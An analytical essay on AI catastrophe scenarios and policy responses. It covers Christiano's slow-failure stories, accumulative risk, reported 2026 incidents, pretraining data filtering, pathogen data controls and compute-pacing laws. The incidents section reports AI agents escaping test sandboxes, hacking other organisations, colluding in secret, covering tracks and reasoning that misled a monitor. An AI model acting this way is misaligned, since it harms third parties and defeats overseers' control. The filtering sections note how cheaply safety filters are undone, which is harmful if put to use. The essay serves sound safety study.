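The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a catastrophe would begin with one powerful machine taking its creators by surprise. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two slower ways to lose control.

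One argument starts with goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it is better at persuading Bob to vote for Alice than at helping Bob decide whether he should. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them. A policing system that prevents 100 burglaries cuts reports from 600 to 540. A system that makes reporting so tedious that only 40% of victims report a burglary cuts reports to 400 without preventing any burglaries. If the city rewards fewer reports, trial and error will favour the second system.

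The city could fix this by surveying residents, and Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to correct without AI, and the AI that helps them is also pursuing something easy to measure. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, so experts disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

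Christiano's other story is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to perform well in training and behave well in tests, because that gets it more influence. It might be useful and harmless for years, until society depended on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. A war or serious cyberattack could set off the failures, and afterwards the influence-seeking systems would be too capable to remove. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

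This catastrophe is gradual, but it may not be gentle. One commenter complained that descriptions of it mislead readers into thinking there are no robot armies, when the AIs described would end up with the military power.

Christiano's account is a serious answer to the critics because it explains how people could have plenty of time and still fail to correct their mistakes. Its weakest point is the assumption that AI overseers will go wrong in much the same way as the systems they oversee. Companies also have reasons to make their finances look better than they are, and investors partly deal with this by paying auditors who have different incentives. Nobody knows whether a similar arrangement would work with AI.

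Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI seeks power and no single advance is transformative. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and support. If AI replaces people as the source of these, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

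In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated evidence has made rational public debate almost impossible, and attackers use networks of household devices against power grids. Civilisation might survive any one of these, but they make one another worse. For example, a government that nobody believes will find it harder to manage a blackout or mass unemployment.

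*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh than for Christiano, whose story takes place in a booming economy. Advanced chips depend on a few factories, reliable electricity and international trade, so a society close to collapse would struggle to keep making them. AI might then stop doing damage before the damage became permanent. Karnofsky also thinks civilisation is fairly robust, since it came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse. Kasirzadeh plausibly explains how AI could make a disaster much worse, but it is less clear why society would never recover.

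Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to gradual harm is their main policy, resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand shocks and adapt. They developed it for potentially catastrophic risks, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they add that it is also important for more diffuse ones.

In a simple model, resilience prevents collapse only if institutions repair damage at least as fast as AI causes it. Suppose society collapses if it loses 50 units of strength, and AI does 5 units of damage a year. If institutions repair 4 units a year, society collapses after 50 years, but if they repair 6, it never does. Fifty years is a long time to correct a mistake, but it helps only if people use it to speed up the repairs or reduce the damage.

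### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OpenAI models were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents collaborated on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

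Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation had also found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

None of these models was a superintelligence, so AI can do harm before an intelligence explosion, or without one. Slow adoption did not prevent the incidents, because they happened in tests and some of the models were unreleased. This is a problem for anyone who relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits, although the harm might have been much greater if industries had already put such agents in charge of something important.

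People noticed only some of these incidents quickly. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it. But The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks after models began colluding in the spring. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that the organisations in the first three Anthropic incidents hadn't detected the attacks. The fourth took place in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after its first search had missed the relevant records.

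The companies also had earlier warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR report from May that documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped test environments or tried to cover their tracks.

The cause was also hard to identify. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because a mistake in the setup had left the internet accessible and Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers re-ran parts of the most worrying incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked and stopped only when the evidence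 was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

The critics can point out that the companies did respond. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models while it improved its safeguards. Anthropic built an exercise that resembled its own incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in the exercise about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%. That is a big improvement, but 30% is still alarming, and a model may behave differently outside a simulation.

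The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will try to take over. The companies had asked the models to hack something and had removed safeguards that released models have. OpenAI's early evidence suggested that its models were pursuing a narrow testing goal. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. None of the models faced a determined attempt to shut it down.

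OpenAI's agents give some support to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, because they sought internet access and allies as a means of passing a test. The support is limited because the test was about breaking into things. The agents were also unlike the AIs Karnofsky describes, which would behave well until they could win.

### What speed adds

Even if AI can be dangerous without an explosion, how fast it improves still matters a great deal, because the people and institutions that have to respond can't all speed up with it.

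*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that recursive self-improvement could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation within companies and society's ability to understand what is happening. AI might speed up safety research too, as Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers suggests. But it can't do as much to speed up a parliament, a court or a board of directors that needs to decide whether to stop.

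Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. If AI had been improving ten times as fast, the industry would have made almost six years' worth of ordinary progress before anyone knew there was a problem. The models that Anthropic then examined would have been far out of date. Bigger jumps between models would also give people fewer chances to learn from weaker systems.

The same is true of gradual harm. Suppose institutions can repair 6 units of damage a year and AI does 5. If AI develops twice as fast and does 10, society loses 4 units a year, even though its institutions are no worse than before. At that rate, a society that collapses after losing 50 units will do so in twelve and a half years.

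Speed also increases the leader's advantage. If AI is improving ten times as fast as usual, a company six months behind is missing what would ordinarily be five years of progress. The leader may then be able to do things that its rival can't detect or resist. Christiano adds that with a fast enough takeoff, the failures in *What failure looks like* would happen inside one AI company instead of across the world, where more people might notice them.

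### Are many systems safer than one?

The world Benthall describes, with many competing systems, sounds safer than one controlled by a single agent. If one system has terrible goals, the others can oppose it, and their owners keep some bargaining power. In the Hugging Face incident, a small example of this, the company used its own open-source models to contain and investigate an attack by OpenAI's models.

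Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among AIs would protect people, because if the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to cooperate against us, the danger depends on their combined number and resources. Christiano thinks a messy, distributed world would just give influence-seeking systems more opportunities to spread. Competition among AIs might not last, either. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggests that AIs could merge far more easily than human organisations can, and that some countries would let one AI run their whole economy to gain an advantage over the others.

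Both sides could be right, depending on how the systems fail. Suppose each advanced AI has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals. If one system controls everything, the risk is 10%. With ten equally powerful systems whose chances are independent, the risk falls to about 1 in 7,000 if the dangerous ones can win only as a majority. But if a single dangerous system can cause a catastrophe alone, perhaps by releasing an engineered virus, the risk rises to about 65%. If developers train all ten in the same way, so that either all or none are dangerous, the risk is 10% again.

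Benthall's picture is therefore safer if the systems are truly different and defence is easier than attack. Neither condition follows from the absence of an explosion. Hugging Face's defenders noticed the attack, but the organisations that Claude broke into didn't. OpenAI's agents cooperated in secret, but they were running on a few models from one company and trying to pass the same kind of test, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

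## Could rules on data and computing hardware reduce the risk?

Rules on computing hardware could slow down a self-improving AI, and rules on a few kinds of dangerous data could limit the harm it does. General limits on collecting and storing data probably wouldn't do much of either.

Benthall's suggestion that regulators should look to hardware and data storage assumes that controlling an AI's inputs makes it harder to improve. But a government can slow AI down by controlling an input only if few people can supply it and developers can't easily replace it.

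### Privacy law and training-data summaries

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using information about identifiable people. It may collect only what its purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. National authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop processing data. In March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for training on that data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks.

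The US Federal Trade Commission went further in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company. Everalbum had to delete the photos it had kept from people who closed their accounts, along with the models it had built from its users' pictures. A similar order against a leading language model would be very expensive for its developer, but the developer could train a replacement on other data.

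The replacement might not be much worse. Hoffmann's formula for a language model's loss gives a rough estimate. If a privacy rule removed a tenth of a developer's text, and the rest was just as good, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of text would rise by about 3%. If the rule removed half, that part would rise by about 21%. The developer could make up some of this with a bigger model or synthetic data. AI can also learn a lot of mathematics and programming without anyone's personal information.

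The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission enforces this requirement, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's AB 2013 has a similar requirement. Your AI Reference (2026) reports that a draft federal bill in June would have overridden AB 2013 and frozen new state laws on AI development for three years, in exchange for binding audits of the largest developers.

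A summary of training data doesn't stop a developer from training on anything. It is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and privacy law is mainly meant to protect privacy. Neither was designed to prevent a catastrophe, but if a summary mentioned a large collection of virology data, a safety regulator would at least know what to investigate.

A commenter on Benthall's forum post thought that strictly limiting access to data would probably slow an intelligence explosion. But the commenter also thought it would be nearly impossible to limit an AI with internet access this way, because the internet contains far more data than the AI could process in a reasonable time. Developers have since made the problem harder by copying much of the public web. A limit on collection that began today would let them keep what they already have, so it would need a deletion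 rule like the one imposed on Everalbum, applied to copies worldwide.

### A model that never learns the facts

A rule that removes the data behind one dangerous ability can do much more than one that removes a tenth of all data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about a dangerous subject from a language model's training data keeps that knowledge out of the model. The paper was mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually leave dangerous facts in the training data and then train the model to refuse to share them, but a few hundred steps of further training can often undo the refusal training.

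O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They used another AI to list terms that appear in papers on subjects such as engineering viruses, and searched every training document for them. The strict filter removed any document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored nearly half of them. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

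O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, because a model could get 46% right by always picking the longest answer. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

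The filtered models were also hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards.

But the filtered models answered questions well when researchers gave them a passage containing the dangerous information, so a model that can search the web may not need to remember it. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using such passages. No defence worked when the attacker both retrained the model and gave it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biology to the training text, but this often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them.

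A company that keeps its model on its own computers could benefit from the first of these weaknesses. It could remove the dangerous facts from the model, store them in a separate database and let only trusted scientists use the two together.

O'Brien and colleagues trained small models and stopped once the unfiltered one could answer half the questions on the standard test. Filtering might work less well on a much more capable model, which could infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

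Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from training data doesn't reliably make a model better behaved. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but can be offensive without them. If they're right, filtering could keep an AI from knowing how to make a more dangerous virus, but it wouldn't give the AI better goals, and Bostrom worries most about an AI's goals.

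### Undoing the filter for $80

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious problem. Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn to predict missing words, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

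Filtering out viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up only 4.8% of the data, made the models clearly worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on others. The effect was larger in larger models. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins gained only about 36% as much skill at predicting viral mutations as models trained on all the data, but 99% as much for other mutations.

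Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Even the largest model recovered its lost performance after at most 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, costing less than $80. They estimate that one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

Computing power is therefore no obstacle to someone who already has the data, but getting the data may be one. The makers of the text and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used reported spending more than $200,000 on them, thousands of times the cost of the attack, but the viral proteins were free to download. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers sometimes cite filtering to justify releasing a model openly, which is a weak justification when anyone can download the data that was filtered out.

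### Who may see data on dangerous viruses?

If data is the hard part, governments could restrict it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at each higher level.

| Level | Examples of data | Main control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Almost all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with a record of who used what |
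| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species or survive outside a host | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval of each use, inside a secure facility |
| 4 | Altered human viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Screening of users in advance |

The secure facilities would work like those that already hold medical records in England and Wales. Researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. If they trained an AI on the most hazardous data, they would have to leave the model in the facility.

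An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting any data. Committees would review those classifications by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal. Most earlier American rules on risky biology applied only to people with government grants, but the new rules would also apply to private companies. If Congress were slow to act, the National Institutes of Health could begin with the researchers it funds.

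This proposal is meant specifically to prevent catastrophe, unlike privacy law. Its biggest limitation is that it covers only new data, so the viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues downloaded would stay public, along with everything else scientists have already published.

Still, Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence that controls on new data could work. When they removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. A model that has never seen a new kind of virus may therefore remain bad at predicting it. But for mutations, the effect was statistically clear only for retroviruses, and they trained each model only once. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their levels would need revision if AI learned to predict how a virus behaves from its genetic sequence alone.

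The levels are also hard to define. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, points out that no expert guidance exists on which data poses a meaningful risk, so developers who leave out viral data are guessing. She wants legitimate researchers to have access to the data, but not through anonymous downloads.

Biologists might reasonably worry that data access controls would delay urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the system would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when scientists around the world needed data on the new virus immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any significant ongoing outbreak. But someone would have to decide that an outbreak was significant, and the data would be most useful before anyone could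 be sure.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available in all of them. No country benefits from making pandemics easier to cause, so an agreement on biological data seems more achievable than one on AI in general.

Even a perfect system of this kind would barely slow an intelligence explosion, because the data that AI researchers need most comes from experiments on their own chips, which a Pathogen Data Board would have no authority over. The system could still matter a great deal after an explosion, or without one, because an AI or a terrorist would have to do dangerous experiments instead of downloading the results.

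### Hard drives and chips

Benthall mentions data storage as well as hardware, but storage is a very poor target for regulation. The 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used to train Qwen3 would take up about 150 terabytes as plain text, which fits on five large hard drives. A regulator who wanted to restrict access to such a dataset by controlling storage would have to track equipment that any small business can buy.

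A commenter under Benthall's post argued that rules on computing equipment strict enough to stop someone from building a dangerous AI would also get in the way of companies that run online games or their own IT departments. The commenter thought such regulation sounded "almost as dystopian as the scenario it is intended to prevent".

For chips, this objection is much weaker than it seemed in 2017, because advanced AI needs so many of them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A server with eight H100 chips, running about as efficiently as Maiwald and colleagues assume, would need almost 120 years to perform that many, and a thousand chips would need about a year. A company that only hosts a game or runs a payroll system will never come near the threshold.

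Developers can legally train a model that crosses the threshold. In the EU, they must then assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, and the Commission can restrict the model if they fail to. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that developers have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risks and what they report, which makes it hard for regulators to compare companies.

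California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect policy in the rest of the United States and abroad.

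Both thresholds therefore come from laws meant to address disasters. They are best understood as a way to decide whom to monitor, and they make AI harder to improve only if the regulator takes further action.

### Will other countries follow?

The same commenter asked how a government could stop other governments from building superintelligence, since no country has a monopoly on powerful computers any more.

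The supply of the best chips is unusually concentrated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print them, and most of the factories that use those machines to make AI chips are in Taiwan. A few governments acting together could therefore control most of the supply. Nobody could control the supply of text this way, because copying a dataset costs almost nothing and, unlike making a chip, doesn't require a factory.

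The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to hold back China's military and its AI industry. The Commerce Department enforces the rules and has both tightened and loosened them. They make AI harder to improve in China, but they don't limit what American companies can build, and a foreign company may be able to rent chips over the internet that it isn't allowed to buy. If an intelligence explosion is most likely to begin at a leading American company, export controls could make it harder to prevent, because they give the US government a lead to protect. They might also help, by giving the government enough of a lead to slow down safely.

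Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits on American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and less valuable algorithms to steal.

This is true but incomplete. Suppose a company a year behind makes half of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower continues at half its old speed and catches up in about two years. The leader's country gains some time to negotiate, but it can't wait indefinitely. Lifland and colleagues see limits within the United States as a first step towards an international agreement, not as a replacement for one.

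### Software gets around the threshold

A limit on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve, because training a dangerous model takes less computation each year. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. At $4 per H100-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues use, that would cost about $330 million. The table shows what the training would take in five years if chip prices stayed the same and software kept improving at various rates.

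| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations after five years | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ | $1.4 million |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ | $3,300 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the model would fall below both California's threshold and the EU's. Ho's best guess for the recent rate is tenfold, but that rate probably couldn't continue for five years if computing power stayed fixed, because some improvements only help in large training runs.

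California's threshold already excludes important models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53 still applies to any company that has trained a model above the threshold, but the company has to publish a report on a new model only if that model is also above it.

A regulator can lower the threshold, but each reduction subjects more people to the rules. A threshold of 10²¹ operations would cover students. Limits on computing power are therefore better at delaying a dangerous ability than at preventing it permanently.

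The problem is less severe for preventing an intelligence explosion than for stopping a terrorist with a small model. Better software lowers the cost of matching last year's best AI, but the company closest to superintelligence will probably still have a huge number of chips, since it can run the same software on more hardware. A rule could cover that company based on its spending as well as its training runs.

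### Where the restricted compute goes

In August 2026, OpenAI unintentionally ran a small test of what happens when someone restricts one use of computing power. On 7 August, the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it limited work on the model to more secure systems. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. But the power assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

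These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction served its purpose of reducing work on the model that worried OpenAI, but it barely reduced the amount of AI research. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should consider what happens to the computing power that a new rule frees up.

The figures cover only reinforcement learning at one company during one week. They also don't show how useful the other work was. If researchers moved to weaker models because they had no better use for the chips, progress may have slowed more than the totals suggest.

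A broader restriction had a much bigger effect. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with many more restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while researchers reorganised their work. A rule about research as a whole can therefore reduce it more than a rule about one model, which mostly moves research elsewhere.

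### Laws that would slow AI down

Benthall concluded that concern about superintelligence was misplaced and that people should turn to policy. In 2026, many people who worry about superintelligence are working on policy, and some of the resulting bills would control how quickly AI improves.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how, until recently, the federal government actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it was worried about overregulation. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

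Congress has moved quickly too. In June, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed that large AI developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, they introduced the core of the proposal as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

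*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. But a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it, so approval at release might come too late to affect self-improvement.

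The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, deals more directly with that problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors also promise fines and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, which could be too late if AI research is accelerating as quickly as some people at METR think. As of early December, none of the three proposals is law.

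A California bill, SB 27, is more specific about hardware. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of its computing power that such a developer could use for research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The rest would have to go to other uses, such as serving customers.

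Capping the share of computing power that a company uses for research would prevent the kind of substitution that OpenAI saw in August, because moving chips from one research project to another wouldn't help the company meet the limit. In the model Tadepalli uses, halving the computing power for research would slow software progress by about 27% if labour stayed the same. If experiments are the bottleneck, it could slow progress by half. But a percentage cap is a weak limit on a company that keeps buying chips. A company that had to cut research from 60% of its computing power to 30% would have as much computing power for research as before once its total supply doubled.

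SB 27 would also make a company wait before using a new model to automate its own research. In the meantime, the company could sell the model, test it, train it further or use it for safety work. This rule targets recursive self-improvement more precisely than any other current proposal because it sets a minimum length for each cycle. With a three-month wait, at most four generations of AI a year could each help build the next. Ord showed that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles keep shrinking towards zero, which a minimum wait would prevent. The rule wouldn't limit how much each generation improved on the last.

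Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill could lead to speed limits on capabilities, and even absolute limits, which the government would adjust over time. He supports it but writes that he wouldn't have supported a similar bill a year ago, for fear that the government would carry it out badly or too aggressively.

Enforcement would be difficult. From outside a company, a regulator can count chips but can't see whether an engineer has asked a new model for help with the next one. To check, it would need access to the company's records and probably its own staff in the building, as the SAFE AI Act proposes.

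## Does concern about superintelligence distract from harms that come from control of data?

Reading about existential risks from AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about surveillance, bias or job losses. Concern about superintelligence might still take money and legislators' time away from those problems, but there is much less evidence about that.

Benthall recommended rules on data because he thought data would limit how far AI could grow. Other critics of Bostrom care about data more directly, because they think people and companies are already using it, with ordinary AI, to do serious harm. If they are right, privacy law could be valuable even though it is a poor way to slow down AI research.

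### Lawrence's review of Bostrom

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2016. He complained that Bostrom never defines intelligence, and defined it himself as the use of information to take decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. He added the reference to a given task after Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, and another reader told him the first version was sloppy.

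Bensinger's correction weakens another of Lawrence's arguments. Lawrence thought a machine with one simple goal couldn't count as superintelligent, because even the simplest human balances many conflicting goals. But if intelligence is relative to a task, a machine that makes paperclips while wasting very little energy is intelligent at making paperclips, whatever other goals it has or lacks. This is close to Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

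Lawrence's doubts about prediction are more convincing. Nobody can simulate the whole world, so forecasters use simplified models, and their errors grow as they look further ahead. If an error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is a thousand times its original size, the forecast lasts about ten days. Making the original error a thousand times smaller adds only about ten more. Lawrence therefore expects intelligence to level off, just as machine tools stopped getting more precise when they reached physical limits, even though engineers were using them to build better ones. He agrees with Bostrom that this will probably happen far above human level, but doesn't think the results will be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggests, since machines already forecast the weather far better than people do.

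Lawrence also criticises Bostrom's example of a machine that has to make a million paperclips. The machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps using up resources to make more. He replies that an intelligent agent would respond to uncertainty by waiting rather than wasting energy. This is true of an agent that cares about energy, but a machine that cares only about its target loses nothing it values by using a planet's resources to go from 99.9% to 99.99% certainty.

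Lawrence thinks Bostrom also overlooks how slowly people communicate. If a computer performs ten billion calculations a second and each produces one bit, it can send one second's results over a fast internet connection in about ten seconds. On Lawrence's rough figures, a person would need about 300,000 years to communicate the results of one second of the brain's calculations. He believes that much of human intelligence developed because people have to guess what others are thinking, and that a machine without this limitation might never match every part of it. Such a machine could still be dangerous, though, without matching people in every respect.

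Lawrence objected most to the omission of data. The neural networks behind recent breakthroughs had performed poorly with the data available in the 1990s, and began to work when researchers had far more, much of it personal. Machines could already predict people's behaviour by applying simple methods to enormous records of what they had done. Lawrence saw rules on data as an opportunity to control how AI develops, and worried that images of Armageddon would distract people from existing problems. Unlike Benthall's argument, his didn't depend on showing that self-improvement would stall.

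### System Zero

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, used the name System Zero for a machine intelligence that can drive people's behaviour by interacting with them subconsciously. The name extends a distinction psychologists often make between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. For example, a social network that picks 20 posts out of 1,000 for someone to read has influenced that person's thinking before it starts. The network can do this without understanding the posts, using only a record of what similar people clicked on.

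Lawrence developed the idea in his book *The Atomic Human* (2024), which he wrote after three years as a director of machine learning at Amazon. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes him as saying that System Zero uses our data "to second-guess us, prejudge what we want and restrict our ...". He worries that a "digital oligarchy" owns these systems and keeps most of the profits, and that generative AI will make manipulation easier.

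He also thinks the owners don't fully understand their own systems. After the 2016 US election, Mark Zuckerberg said it was crazy to think Facebook had helped elect Donald Trump. The company then investigated for 11 months and found that a Russian organisation had used Facebook to reach 126 million Americans. This is good evidence that Facebook didn't know what was happening on its own platform, but it doesn't show how many votes the organisation's messages changed.

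Lawrence is less persuasive when he dismisses the risk of an AI takeover. He observes that none of the systems he has worked with has "expressed any ill will towards me". The models that broke into Hugging Face didn't need ill will to do it, and the influence-seeking systems that Christiano describes would behave well until they had a good chance of winning.

Lawrence's System Zero is a problem even if no AI ever tries to take over. It resembles Christiano's example of a machine that is better at persuading Bob to vote for Alice than at helping him decide. But Christiano fears that people will lose the ability to correct such machines, whereas System Zero may be doing exactly what its owner wants. If the machine is aligned with Alice, solving the alignment problem wouldn't help Bob, but limiting what Alice may know about him might.

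### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor share many of Lawrence's priorities, but they argue from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means similar to electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually while people stayed in control. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

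Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The company Epic sold a more complicated system for predicting sepsis, which did well in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

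These examples show that slow progress wouldn't reassure Lawrence, because even an old statistical formula can affect whether someone goes to prison. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow progress carries serious dangers, including mass surveillance, entrenched discrimination and concentrated power. They think these harms are unlikely to be existential but, if AI is a normal technology, far more important than the catastrophic risks.

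If only a few companies have powerful AI, governments can watch them closely, which might help to contain a superintelligence. But those companies would face less competition and have more power over everyone else. Encouraging open models would spread the power but make a dangerous AI harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience over restrictions on who may build AI. Many of the measures they propose, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, would be useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

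### The reply from the authors of "AI 2027"

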